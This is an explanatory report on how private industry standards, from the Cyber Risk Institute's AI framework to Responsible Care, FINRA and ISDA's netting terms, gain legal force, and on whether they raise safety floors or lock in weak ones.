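# How industry consortia shape AI safety rules before regulators act: the record from finance

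## How a private standard becomes a public rule

A private standard is a rule that a body outside government writes. At first it binds firms only through contracts, membership conditions or their own choice, but public authorities often give such rules legal force later. Finance has about a century of examples, and rules for artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to follow the same path. It is unclear whether this practice raises an industry's minimum level of safety or fixes a weak minimum in place. In February 2026 the US Treasury published a framework for managing AI risk in financial firms, announced in *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use in the Financial Sector*. *AI in the Crosshairs*, by the law firm Taft, reports that the Cyber Risk Institute, the banks' own standards body, wrote the framework.

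The institute is an industry consortium, a body that competing firms run or fund to write common rules, contracts or controls. A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is also private, but it writes and enforces binding rules for its industry under a government agency's supervision. A supervisor is the public authority that examines firms or oversees an SRO. Soft law is guidance that creates no legal duty but that examiners, courts or contract partners may treat as expected practice. The safety floor is the level of protection that even the least careful firm in an industry provides. Lock-in occurs when a weak standard persists because laws, contracts and systems have been built around it.

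### Routes to legal force

Adoption is any act by which a public authority gives a private standard force, and some forms bind firms far more tightly than others. The weakest form is use in examinations. An examiner who knows the industry's published framework may ask a bank to explain why it lacks a control the framework lists, even though no statute requires that control. Two weeks after the Treasury released the AI framework, the law firm ZwillGen classed it as soft law in *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) and predicted that it would become a reference in examinations, audits and contract negotiations, even where no regulator writes it into a rule.

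Courts can use a standard in a similar way. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025), a law-review article in favour of private AI standards, points out that following a widely accepted standard may count as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, that a firm took reasonable care. A public promise to follow a standard also has legal weight, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against firms that deceive the public.

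Official endorsement goes further, because an authority puts its own name to the text. The U.S. Treasury did this with its *Financial Services Sector-Specific Goals* (2026), a set of voluntary cybersecurity goals for the outside suppliers that financial firms depend on. It developed the goals with an industry council and drew on expectations already in the Cyber Risk Institute's cybersecurity profile. The stated aim was to reduce risk "without adding new requirements or expanding regulation".

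A safe harbour protects a firm that meets a stated condition, such as compliance with a named standard, from a liability or restriction that would otherwise apply. A firm may choose not to meet the condition, but it then goes without that protection. The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision. European standards bodies are responsible for writing "harmonised standards" to support the act. Once the European Commission has listed one of these standards, the law presumes that a system that meets it also meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

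A private standard becomes mandatory when a law incorporates it by reference, meaning that a statute or regulation requires compliance with a named outside document instead of stating the rule itself. The law commonly names a particular edition, and a better edition then has no legal force until the authority amends its rule. Access can also be a problem. Mueller and Yoo note that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, cost 199 Swiss francs in 2025. If a law incorporated it, firms would have to pay to read their own legal duties.

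Approval of rules written by a self-regulatory organization (SRO) is the strongest route because the SRO can keep writing new rules, whereas incorporation gives force to one document. The SRO drafts each rule and submits it to a government agency. Once the agency approves the rule, the SRO can discipline members who break it. FINRA, which regulates brokers in the United States, works this way.

A public authority can also override a private standard by replacing it, cancelling it, or adding limits it lacked. How hard this is depends partly on how the standard gained its force. An examiner can stop asking about a standard within weeks, but a standard named in a statute usually stays there until the legislature votes to remove it.

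### Why firms write rules first

Firms adopt private standards for some reasons that have little to do with government. Common specifications let products work together and make contracts cheaper to negotiate. A firm that cannot tell what a court or examiner will expect may also prefer a concrete list of practices to an open-ended duty, especially if it is too small to employ specialists.

Safety codes need a further explanation, since each firm bears its own compliance costs while the whole industry shares the benefit. Writing for the US National Academies, Jennifer Nash observed that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and government regard as untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking in self-control. Firms in such industries share a reputation. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) notes that the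 costs of a failure to self-regulate often fall on the industry, not just on individual firms.

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that people who did not live near a plant did not distinguish between chemical companies. Careful companies therefore had reason to worry about careless ones, and all of them about new legislation.

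### The pre-emption model

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) built an economic model of firms that regulate themselves to prevent a law. They treat political action like market entry. In standard models of entry, an established firm keeps a rival out by making entry unprofitable. In their model, the potential entrants are consumers, who find political action burdensome, and firms keep them out of politics by voluntarily providing part of what they want.

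Suppose, for example, that a strict law would bring the public benefits worth 100 and cost firms 80, and that a campaign to pass it would cost the public 60. Without a private standard, the campaign is worthwhile because it leaves the public with a net gain of 40. Now suppose the firms adopt a modest standard that costs them 25 and brings the public benefits worth 40. The strict law would then add only 60 in benefits, which equals the cost of the campaign, so the public has no reason to start one and the firms pay 25 instead of 80.

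| What would have happened without the standard | Public's net gain without it | Public's net gain with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 0 | 40 | +40 |
| The strict law, after a campaign costing 60 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| The strict law, where the private standard delivers only 10 of the promised 40 | 40 | 10 | −30 |

If no law would have come, the public gains outright from the private standard, which firms might still adopt because they overestimated the threat of a law or wanted to repair their reputation. If the strict law would have come and the standard works as promised, the public breaks even and the firms save 55, which looks like an efficient bargain. But the safety floor is 40 instead of the 100 the law would have set, so people who would have been protected by the law without paying for the campaign are worse off. The harm is clearest when the standard delivers less than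 promised, because campaigners gave up a good law for a standard that firms did not carry out.

Evidence supports both halves of the mechanism. Maxwell and colleagues found that firms cut toxic releases as the threat of regulation rose, which they measured by membership of conservation groups. The measure is imperfect, because such groups may also press firms directly. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, reports experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Relatively modest voluntary programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking stricter rules, most strongly when every company in the industry took part. The experiments recorded people's responses, not what happened to actual bills, but they suggest that a consortium, which can sign up a whole industry at once, is better placed than any single firm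 to forestall a law.

### Arguments for and against private standards

Mueller and Yoo defend private standards for AI as a "second-best" choice, meaning the best of several flawed options. Much of their case is about expertise. Agencies cannot match private-sector pay for new AI PhDs, which can reach $800,000, and a few generalists in government could not cover uses as different as driving and medical diagnosis. Private standards also apply across borders more easily than national laws, so a firm can build one system to a common specification instead of several to conflicting ones.

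Mueller and Yoo also argue that private bodies can act faster than legislators. European legislators spent more than a year drafting the AI Act assuming that each system would serve a particular use, and had to rework it after the release of ChatGPT. This is good evidence that legislators were late, but not that a private body had a better rule ready. Private bodies can misjudge a technology too. In the 1980s the International Organization for Standardization planned an elaborate network architecture in advance, with the backing of many governments, and it lost to simpler protocols that internet engineers had already shown to work. Wide consultation also slows a standards body down, as Mueller and Yoo acknowledge. The fastest body is likely to be a small group of firms that already agree, and that group has the weakest claim to represent anyone else.

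The main objection is capture, in which the firms with the most at stake bend the rules to suit themselves. A large company can steer a standard towards requirements that it already meets and that smaller rivals can barely afford, creating a barrier to entry. Large companies employ people who work only on standards, while civil society groups often cannot spare the time to attend. Consensus voting only partly solves this, because consensus does not mean unanimity. Mueller and Yoo give the example of a body in which civil society groups make up 15% of participants. If nearly all of the other 85% support a proposal and have made a genuine effort to resolve the objections, the body can declare a consensus even though most of the civil society groups are opposed. Requiring consensus within each class of participants would prevent this.

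They respond to the charge of capture by noting, correctly, that government agencies suffer from it too. But they are arguing for open bodies in which outsiders have a real say, and they criticize even the established international organizations on this point. Their argument gives much less support to a closed consortium of competing AI developers.

The other standing objection is free riding, since a firm can enjoy the reputation that a code brings without doing the work it requires. Mueller and Yoo rely heavily on the threat of government regulation to keep voluntary standards effective. Yet they also cite hostility to the administrative state under the second Trump administration as a reason to favour private standards, which demand less of government. That hostility makes the threat less believable. In the numerical example, if the cost of a campaign rises from 60 to 80, a private standard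 worth only 20 is enough to prevent the campaign.

### Responsible Care, a code without sanctions

The US chemical industry was an unusually good test of free riding. In October 1989 its trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes, and the codes contained more than 100 management practices. They specified what members had to do but not what results they had to achieve. Members had to keep reducing waste, for instance, but each set its own target, and King and Lenox remark that a programme to save office paper could have satisfied the requirement. Members graded their own progress every year, and no outsider had to check the grades. The association had not expelled anyone for falling short, partly because antitrust law restricts the penalties that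 competitors may impose on one another.

King and Lenox could measure the programme's effect because federal law required plants to report their toxic emissions. They used reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and added up each facility's emissions. For each narrow branch of the industry and each year, they then estimated what a facility of a given size would normally emit:

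expected emissions = α + β₁ × size + β₂ × size²

Size is based on the number of employees, and the data for each branch and year determine α, β₁ and β₂. A facility that emitted more than expected was dirtier than its peers.

Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme, as were large firms and firms with well-known names. Economists call this adverse selection. A code that cannot exclude poor performers attracts the firms with the most to hide, although they may also join because they have much to learn. Members did not improve faster than non-members. They improved more slowly in the basic regressions, but the difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. The controlled test had little data to draw on, because it depends on firms that joined or left during the period. It is therefore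 safer to conclude that the programme showed no benefit for emissions than that it made members worse. Its early record on accidents looks better.

According to King in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, the association later added outside verification and a system for disciplining members, and there were early signs that these were working. Later studies of third-party certification, which became mandatory in 2005, are less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) examined 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no statistically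 significant effect on accidents. Neither result proves that certification did nothing, but together they make it unlikely that the programme had lacked only inspection.

An industry code may work better when a regulator backs it. King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's safety body, which earlier research had judged highly successful. The institute twice gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. But the nuclear industry also had fewer firms and less competition than the chemical industry, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the institute's success came from the threat of sanctions.

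### Evidence of a raised floor or of lock-in

Showing that a standard has raised the minimum level of conduct requires comparing conduct before and after its adoption, including at firms outside the scheme. Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole chemical industry fell by nearly half over the decade that King and Lenox studied. A study of members alone could have credited the Responsible Care scheme with this industry-wide decline. The comparison also depends on public data, and King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

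Average performance can improve because careful firms get better while careless ones stay the same. The relevant figures are therefore losses, breaches or violations among the worst performers, including firms that never joined. Members can also be among the worst performers, and in the chemical industry the dirtier firms were more likely to be members. Compliance rates are also poor evidence when a code lists activities without specifying results, since a firm can complete every activity and remain as dangerous as before.

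A telling measure of lock-in is how long a known flaw survives. *Policing Pollution* (Gunningham 1994), a report for Australia's Criminology Research Council, had already identified collective action problems and other weaknesses in Responsible Care. Certification became mandatory in the United States eleven years later, although the industry association owned the programme and could change it without a legislature's permission. Such a delay does not establish lock-in by itself, because the members may have preferred a lenient code. The case for lock-in is much stronger when the industry and its supervisors both accept that a standard is defective, but it stays in use because a statute, a contract or a computer system still depends on it.

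## Brokers' self-regulation in the United States, from an industry code to FINRA

Antitrust law was one reason the chemical industry's association did not expel careless members. American stockbrokers avoided this problem in the 1930s with the help of Congress. Their association, now the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), can fine or expel a firm, and an expelled firm generally has to leave the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA.

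### From a recovery code to a statute

The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 allowed trade groups to write "codes of fair competition". Once the president approved a code, it bound every firm in the industry and was exempt from antitrust law. The Investment Bankers Association of America drafted one for firms that sold new securities. President Roosevelt approved it in November 1933, and rules of fair practice followed in 1934. In May 1935, the Supreme Court struck down the codes in a case about a Brooklyn poultry business, holding that Congress had handed over lawmaking power with almost no standards to guide its use.

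The bankers' code lost its legal force, but the committee that ran it stayed together and in 1936 became a voluntary body, the Investment Bankers Conference. It had no authority over dealers who didn't join. The SEC lacked the staff to inspect all of the thousands of small firms trading "over the counter", meaning directly with customers and one another instead of on an exchange. The agency and the industry worked out a bill together, and Congress passed it in 1938 as the Maloney Act.

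The act allowed dealers' associations to register with the SEC. An association had to write rules against fraud and give accused members a hearing, and the SEC could strike down its rules and review its penalties. Membership remained voluntary, but an association could forbid its members to give outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another. If a new bond sold for $1,000 to the public and $990 to member dealers, a dealer outside the association would pay $1,000 and make nothing on the resale. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered in 1939 and never faced a serious rival. Its successor, FINRA, is still the only registered national securities association, according to *FINRA Under Fire*, the law firm Quinn Emanuel's survey of the legal challenges to FINRA.

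William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, wanted the industry to lead while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door, loaded, well oiled". Authority then moved towards the agency, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group. In 1975 Congress responded to gaps in self-regulation by expanding the SEC's power to approve and change private rules. Most rules now needed the SEC's approval first, whereas a new NASD rule had previously taken effect unless the SEC objected in time. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for nearly every firm that deals in securities with the public. The NASD took over the New York Stock Exchange's regulation of member firms in 2007 and changed its name to FINRA.

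### Rules, examinations and penalties

FINRA's members pay for it through assessments on their revenue and fees for registering brokers, among other charges, and it receives no money from Congress. Its staff draft most rules, often with advice from committees of members. After the board approves a draft, FINRA files it with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. The SEC then normally has 45 days to approve the rule, reject it or open a longer review, and the whole process can take up to 240 days. The SEC must approve a rule it finds consistent with the securities laws, even if it would have written a different one. Fee changes and some minor rules take effect on filing, though the SEC can suspend them within 60 days.

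The SEC can also add to, delete from or cancel a FINRA rule that is already in force. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), which proposes a similar body for AI developers, notes that the SEC rarely does so. In 1988 the SEC used this power to stop exchanges and the NASD from listing companies that took votes away from existing shareholders. A federal appeals court threw the rule out two years later because Congress had not given the agency authority over how companies distribute voting power.

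Examiners visit each firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. If they find a possible violation, FINRA's enforcement staff can negotiate a settlement, which is how most cases end, or file a complaint. A hearing officer employed by FINRA and two panellists from the industry then hear the case. According to FINRA, their decision becomes final after 45 days unless someone appeals to its National Adjudicatory Council or the council calls the case in for review. The losing firm or broker then has 30 days to ask the SEC for a review, according to an SEC notice (2025). The SEC can uphold, reduce or cancel the penalty, but not increase it. The last appeal is to a federal appeals court.

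Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer who represents brokers in such cases, calls the SEC's review "symbolic at best" in Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*. He objects that the SEC relies on the record from FINRA's own proceedings, while an ordinary court would give the accused far more opportunity to present contrary evidence.

People from outside the industry hold most of the seats on FINRA's board. FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) describes a board of 22 to 25 governors, made up of the chief executive, ten industry governors and a majority of public governors. Thomas counts 12 public governors. Small firms elect three of the industry governors, mid-size firms one and large firms three, and FINRA appoints the other three. A public governor may not have a material business relationship with a member firm. The public majority originated in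 the worst scandal in the NASD's history.

### The missing odd eighths

Until 2006 the NASD owned Nasdaq, a market in which competing dealers posted the prices at which they would buy and sell each share. The difference between the best buying and selling prices is the spread, which investors pay as a cost of trading. In the early 1990s dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, or steps of 12.5 cents. If they competed freely, they should have used odd eighths (⅛, ⅜, ⅝ and ⅞) about as often as even ones.

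*Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (William Christie and Paul Schultz, 1994) compares 1991 quotes for 100 of the most active Nasdaq shares with quotes for 100 shares of similar price and company size on the New York and American stock exchanges. Quotes on those two exchanges covered the full range of eighths. For 70 of the 100 Nasdaq shares, including Apple, dealers hardly ever quoted an odd eighth, so the spread was at least 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose $250 at that spread, compared with $125 at a spread of an eighth of a dollar.

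Christie and Schultz found that trading volume and the other usual influences on spreads could not explain the pattern, and they raised the possibility of tacit collusion. Other economists replied that traders in many markets favour round numbers without any agreement. Newspapers reported the findings on 26 and 27 May 1994. On 27 May dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began to use odd eighths, and average spreads in those shares fell by nearly half, as Christie, Schultz and Jeffrey Harris showed in a second paper. The change made the round-number explanation hard to believe, because a habit would hardly have disappeared overnight among almost all the dealers at once.

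The SEC's own investigation, published in August 1996, found that dealers had followed a pricing convention and pressured those who broke it. NASD staff had seen signs of the convention by 1990 but had not acted on them. They had, however, pursued small firms that the dealers disliked because they traded quickly against out-of-date quotes. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that the SEC concluded dealers had unduly influenced the NASD's regulatory work. The settlement's 14 undertakings included substantial public representation in the NASD's governance and an independent internal audit function. The NASD also agreed to spend $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement.

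The SEC introduced its own order-handling rules rather than leaving reform to the NASD. The rules, which took effect from January 1997, required dealers to display customers' orders that offered better prices than their own. Michael Barclay and colleagues (1999) found in *Effects of Market Reform on the Trading Costs and Depths of Nasdaq Stocks* that spreads narrowed by about 30%. The SEC applied the rules to 50 shares on the first day and added others in stages, which makes it easier to separate the rules' effect from general movements in the market.

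FINRA now wants to give up the public majority on its board. Bureaucracy Times reports that a proposal FINRA filed on 2 November 2026 would shrink the board to between 13 and 20 members, with one or two more industry governors than public ones. FINRA argues mainly that the NASD's sale of Nasdaq in 2006 removed the conflict of interest behind the 1996 safeguards. It adds that its audit committee would keep a public majority and that the SEC would still oversee its work. The sale did remove the conflict that produced the quoting scandal, but member firms still have an interest in lenient examinations and small fines, whoever owns Nasdaq.

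### Advisers who offend again

The Nasdaq case concerned dealers in a wholesale market. For ordinary customers, a better test is what happens to the people who sell them investments. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, 2019) used BrokerCheck, FINRA's public database, to follow about 1.2 million people who worked as advisers between 2005 and 2015. Its definition of misconduct included awards and settlements won by customers, sanctions imposed by regulators, and dismissals after allegations.

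About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the share was above 15%. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after an offence, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year, which partly undid the discipline their former firms had imposed. The firms that hired them tended to have more offenders already.

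BrokerCheck can overstate or understate misconduct. A firm may settle a weak complaint because a hearing would cost more, which makes misconduct look more common than it is. Brokers can also ask arbitrators to erase complaints. *Deleting Misconduct* (Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob, 2021) found that brokers who had obtained an erasure were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to engage in new misconduct, so the erasures had removed useful warnings from the database. In 2023 FINRA tightened the procedure, and many requests now need the unanimous agreement of three specially trained arbitrators.

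In 2015 two FINRA economists, Hammad Qureshi and Jonathan Sokobin, reported that brokers' records could predict harm to investors. The fifth of brokers that a statistical model ranked as riskiest accounted for more than 55% of the harm in their sample. Since 2021 a firm has had to consult FINRA before it takes on a broker who has a recent criminal record or at least two other serious entries from the previous five years. Another rule, in force since 2022, lets FINRA label a whole firm "restricted" and make it set aside cash for customers who win claims against it.

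*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that FINRA did not apply the new label to any firm in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms, used public information on customer complaints, regulatory actions and brokers who had come from expelled firms to identify at least 13 firms that it thought should have received the label. FINRA was not necessarily wrong about these firms, because a poor score only starts a review under the rule. FINRA's staff may decide that the numbers misrepresent the danger, and a firm has one chance to avoid the label by dismissing brokers. If several firms did so, the rule may have worked even though no firm was labeled. The public cannot tell whether this happened or FINRA was lenient, because FINRA conducts the reviews in private.

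FINRA has also been criticized for the size of its penalties. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, a former FINRA head of enforcement, has said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. Such fines do little to raise the minimum standard of conduct. Expulsion is a much stronger sanction, but FINRA's power to expel firms has been challenged on constitutional grounds.

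### Private nondelegation and the Alpine case

The private nondelegation doctrine limits how far Congress can hand government power to private bodies. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers agree with miners on hours and wages that would bind everyone else in the industry. Four years later it upheld a coal law under which producers proposed prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The private body had to remain subordinate to a public one, and courts used similar reasoning to uphold the NASD.

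Whether a self-regulatory organization is lawful can depend on whether its government supervisor has the power to change its rules. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that Congress had given a private horse-racing authority too much power, because the Federal Trade Commission could only accept or reject the authority's rules. Congress responded by letting the commission modify them, much as the SEC can modify FINRA's rules. Another appeals court then upheld the amended law. Such a power may therefore keep a self-regulatory organization lawful even if the supervisor seldom uses it.

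Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, brought the leading challenge to FINRA. In March 2022, a FINRA panel found that the firm had misused customers' funds and charged unfair prices. The panel expelled Alpine and ordered it to stop the practices and pay more than $2.3 million in restitution. Alpine appealed within FINRA and sued in federal court that October. In April 2023, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*, FINRA began a faster expulsion case after determining that Alpine had committed more than 35,000 violations of the order to stop.

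Alpine argued that if FINRA is private, Congress has given it too much government power, and that if it is part of the government, the Constitution requires public officials to appoint the officers who hear its cases. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington accepted a narrow part of the first claim. It held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through the faster procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the firm would be out of business before any public official had looked at the case. On 2 June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal. FINRA proposed the same day to delay expulsions until the SEC had reviewed them, and it later changed its rules. The change does not cover penalties against individuals, so FINRA can still bar a broker from the industry before the SEC has reviewed the case.

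The rest of the suit returned to the trial court, where Judge Beryl Howell dismissed it on 23 April 2026. She ruled for FINRA on seven of eight claims. The eighth concerned the right to a jury trial, and Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reports that she ruled Alpine must take it directly to an appeals court. Howell held that FINRA is a private body subordinate to the SEC, which can revise FINRA's rules and undo its penalties. She remarked that private parties had founded the NASD "without any government intervention". That is true only in a narrow sense, because a statute Congress passed the year before had set out what such an association must do and given dealers a financial reason to join.

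One of Alpine's lawyers says the firm will appeal. The original expulsion is also unresolved. FINRA's appeal council upheld it in March 2025 but suspended it until the SEC could review the case, according to InvestmentNews' *Finra moves to boot Alpine Securities* (2025). Alpine applied for that review in April, and an SEC order (2025) gave FINRA until 10 October, three and a half years after the panel's decision, to file its brief. Reviewing an expulsion before it takes effect protects firms from being wrongly expelled, but it also lets those that deserve expulsion keep dealing with customers for longer.

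The jury question may prove more dangerous for FINRA. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that defendants are entitled to a jury when the SEC seeks civil penalties for fraud. Eric Smith, who controlled a brokerage but had never registered with FINRA, cited that decision to challenge a lifetime ban and an order to repay more than $130,000. InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026) reports that he lost, having failed to raise the argument before the SEC, but that the majority suggested he might otherwise have been entitled to a jury. One judge added that FINRA's defenders rely on a long history of voluntary membership, which ended in 1983. Quinn Emanuel describes a suit filed in Delaware in April 2026, in which two registered firms and their chief executive combine the jury argument with all the main objections to FINRA's structure.

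### What SEC supervision added

Supervision by the SEC made it lawful for competing brokers to punish one another, whereas the chemical industry's association had no such supervisor. In 1959 the New York Stock Exchange told its members to cut their private telephone lines to Harold Silver, a dealer in Dallas, and refused to explain why. The Supreme Court allowed Silver's antitrust suit in 1963, partly because the SEC had no power to review the exchange's action against him. In 1975 the court rejected an antitrust challenge to the exchange's fixed commissions because the SEC did supervise those.

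The SEC could also impose changes that members had little reason to vote for. Dealers profited from wide spreads, and the NASD left the quoting convention alone for at least four years after its staff saw the signs. But the SEC's supervision did not uncover the problem. It had overseen the NASD for more than half a century when two finance professors counted how often dealers quoted prices in odd eighths. The most thorough study of adviser misconduct also came from academics. Both groups relied on detailed records that outsiders could obtain. FINRA's decisions about restricted firms are private, which makes them much harder to check.

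These cases are better evidence that the SEC could correct particular failures than that the whole system raised the safety floor. Nearly every American brokerage must belong to FINRA, so there is no comparable group outside it, and the figures on repeat offenders show that the floor remained low in places. Alpine's case illustrates the Cato Institute's argument that each increase in federal control brings back some of the delay self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

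The SEC must now decide whether to approve FINRA's request for an industry majority on its board, which would put the public governors in the minority. It must separately decide whether to release FINRA from its 1996 undertaking on governance. Thomas points out that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so the strictness of the SEC's supervision may change with each administration. The public governors will matter more if that supervision weakens.

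## Derivatives dealers' contract terms in bankruptcy law

FINRA's rules bind brokers because Congress gave the association legal powers and a government supervisor. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade association for firms that deal privately in derivatives, has neither. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. ISDA wrote a standard contract for these trades, and many legislatures changed insolvency law so that the contract's terms would remain enforceable when one side went bankrupt.

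In an interest rate swap, for example, one party pays a fixed rate on $100 million and the other pays a rate that moves with the market, although neither has lent the other $100 million. Two large dealers may have thousands of such trades with each other. The ISDA master agreement brings them under one contract, which defines default, sets collateral terms and specifies how to calculate damages. It also provides for close-out netting. If one party defaults, the other may end all the trades at once, value them and combine the gains and losses into a single sum that one party owes the other.

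### Who pays for netting

Suppose A owes B 100 on one trade and B owes A 90 on another. B fails, with other assets worth 300 and debts of 910 to other creditors. Without netting, A pays its 100 into the pool of assets that B's creditors share. The pool grows to 400 and the claims on it total 1,000, so every creditor receives 40% of what it is owed. A recovers 36 of its 90. With netting, A pays 10 and has no further claim.

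| | Without netting | With netting |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | 100 | 10 |
| A recovers | 36 | 0 |
| A's net payment | 64 | 10 |
| B's other creditors receive | 364 | 310 |
| Their recovery rate | 40% | 34% |

A gains 54 at the expense of B's other creditors. Netting does not increase the total recovered from B, so the public-interest case for it depends on preventing harm elsewhere, such as the failure of A.

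The example somewhat overstates the effect in the United States, where ordinary creditors can also set off some mutual debts, though they need a court's permission. But other bankruptcy rules would get in the way of close-out. An automatic stay stops creditors from collecting debts or seizing collateral while the court deals with the firm's affairs. The bankrupt firm can keep contracts that favour it and reject the others, so B could demand the 100 and leave A to claim the 90 alongside other creditors. It can also often recover payments it made to particular creditors in the 90 days before it filed for bankruptcy. US law exempts derivatives from most of these rules through safe harbours, which apply to creditors who hold the right kind of contract.

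### How the exemptions grew

ISDA played no part in the first exemptions. In 1977 Stuart Root, a New York lawyer, told a Senate subcommittee that commodity futures brokers had to be able to close out an insolvent customer's account to prevent "a potential domino effect". Schwarcz and Sharon (2013), in *The Bankruptcy-Law Safe Harbor for Derivatives*, note that his only evidence was a court case about one trader who had not met his broker's demand for more money. Root did not explain why asking a court first would topple other firms. Congress nevertheless put narrow exemptions into the Bankruptcy Code of 1978, and it expected courts to block a particular set-off if it would harm the bankrupt firm.

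Congress extended the exemptions to securities trades in 1982 and to repurchase agreements, or repos, in 1984. In a repo, a firm sells a security and promises to buy it back, often the next day, at a slightly higher price, so the deal is in effect a short secured loan. In 1988 ISDA backed a bill to exempt swaps as well, telling Congress that the new protections "closely paralleled" the earlier ones. But they differed in at least one important way, by expressly protecting netting. The bill became law in 1990.

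The widest extension followed the 1998 near-failure of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose derivatives had a face value of more than $1.4 trillion. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together 14 of the fund's trading partners, which put in $3.6 billion to prevent its collapse. A working group of federal regulators concluded in 1999 that close-out netting would have reduced losses if the fund had defaulted, and it asked Congress to strengthen the exemptions. ISDA had already proposed wording for many of the changes in 1996. ISDA later stated in a court brief that it had "played a significant role in the drafting" of the resulting act, which Congress passed in 2005.

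The 2005 act extended most of the exempt categories to any "similar" agreement and allowed netting across different kinds of contract. Randal Picker, a law professor speaking for a group of bankruptcy specialists, had told Congress he saw no sign that markets were suffering without this broader netting. He warned that such netting could take cash from a firm that needed it to survive. Congress kept the provision and amended the exemptions again in 2006.

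Schwarcz and Sharon call this history path dependence because each exemption became an argument for the next, and nobody examined with much care the original claim that one firm's failure would cause others. Their account of how the statutory text grew is persuasive. But federal regulators, including the Federal Reserve, also wanted the 2005 changes, so industry pressure is only part of the explanation. Schwarcz and Sharon also acknowledge that they did not independently analyze whether the exemptions do more good than harm.

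To spread its terms abroad, ISDA publishes opinions from local law firms on whether a country's courts would enforce netting, and it offers governments a model act to copy. It had published opinions on more than 70 countries by the time it updated the model act (ISDA 2018). Abu Dhabi's financial free zone based the netting rules in its 2015 insolvency regulations on the model act, according to MENA Herald.

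Bank capital rules made the opinions valuable. Since the mid-1990s the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, has let a bank count its net exposure instead of its gross exposure if it has legal opinions that courts would enforce the netting. In the example, A's current exposure to B would be zero instead of 90. Trading is therefore more expensive for banks in a country whose courts might not enforce netting, which gives its government a reason to adopt something like ISDA's model. However, the committee refused to recognise contracts that let the solvent party avoid paying what it owed a defaulter, an option that ISDA's 1992 agreement had offered.

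### The dispute over contagion

Defenders of the exemptions argue that if A has to pay 100 now and wait years for 36, it may be unable to pay its own creditors. A also can't tell whether its trades with B are still in force, so it doesn't know how much protection to buy elsewhere while prices move. Ending the trades at once solves both problems.

In 2005, Edwards and Morrison defended the exemptions on different grounds. A bankruptcy court freezes a firm's assets to keep together those worth more inside the firm than outside it. That is often true of a factory's machinery, but they argued that it is never true of a derivatives contract, so the firm loses no such extra value when a creditor ends one. They also recognised that lenders would want to disguise loans as derivatives. They thought this problem was probably small, but warned Congress to consider it before widening the exemptions.

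It has since become harder to call the problem small. In 2009 a federal appeals court reversed a ruling that ordinary contracts to supply natural gas fell outside the exemptions. Schwarcz (2025) reports in *Bankruptcy's Demise* that law firms now advise clients to write financing agreements as securities contracts, forwards or swaps so that bankruptcy law will not apply to them.

In the most influential criticism, *The Derivatives Market's Payment Priorities as Financial Crisis Accelerator* (Roe, 2011), the Harvard law professor Mark Roe argues that a creditor who can seize collateral on the day of a bankruptcy has little reason to care, in the years before it, whether the borrower is sound. Without that right, such creditors would lend less to weak firms, charge them more or insist on a safer balance sheet. His best example is Bear Stearns, an investment bank that nearly collapsed in March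 2008. Between 1990 and 2008, its net repo borrowing rose from 7% of its liabilities to nearly 20%, and from twice its equity to six times. By 2008, much of that borrowing fell due every morning.

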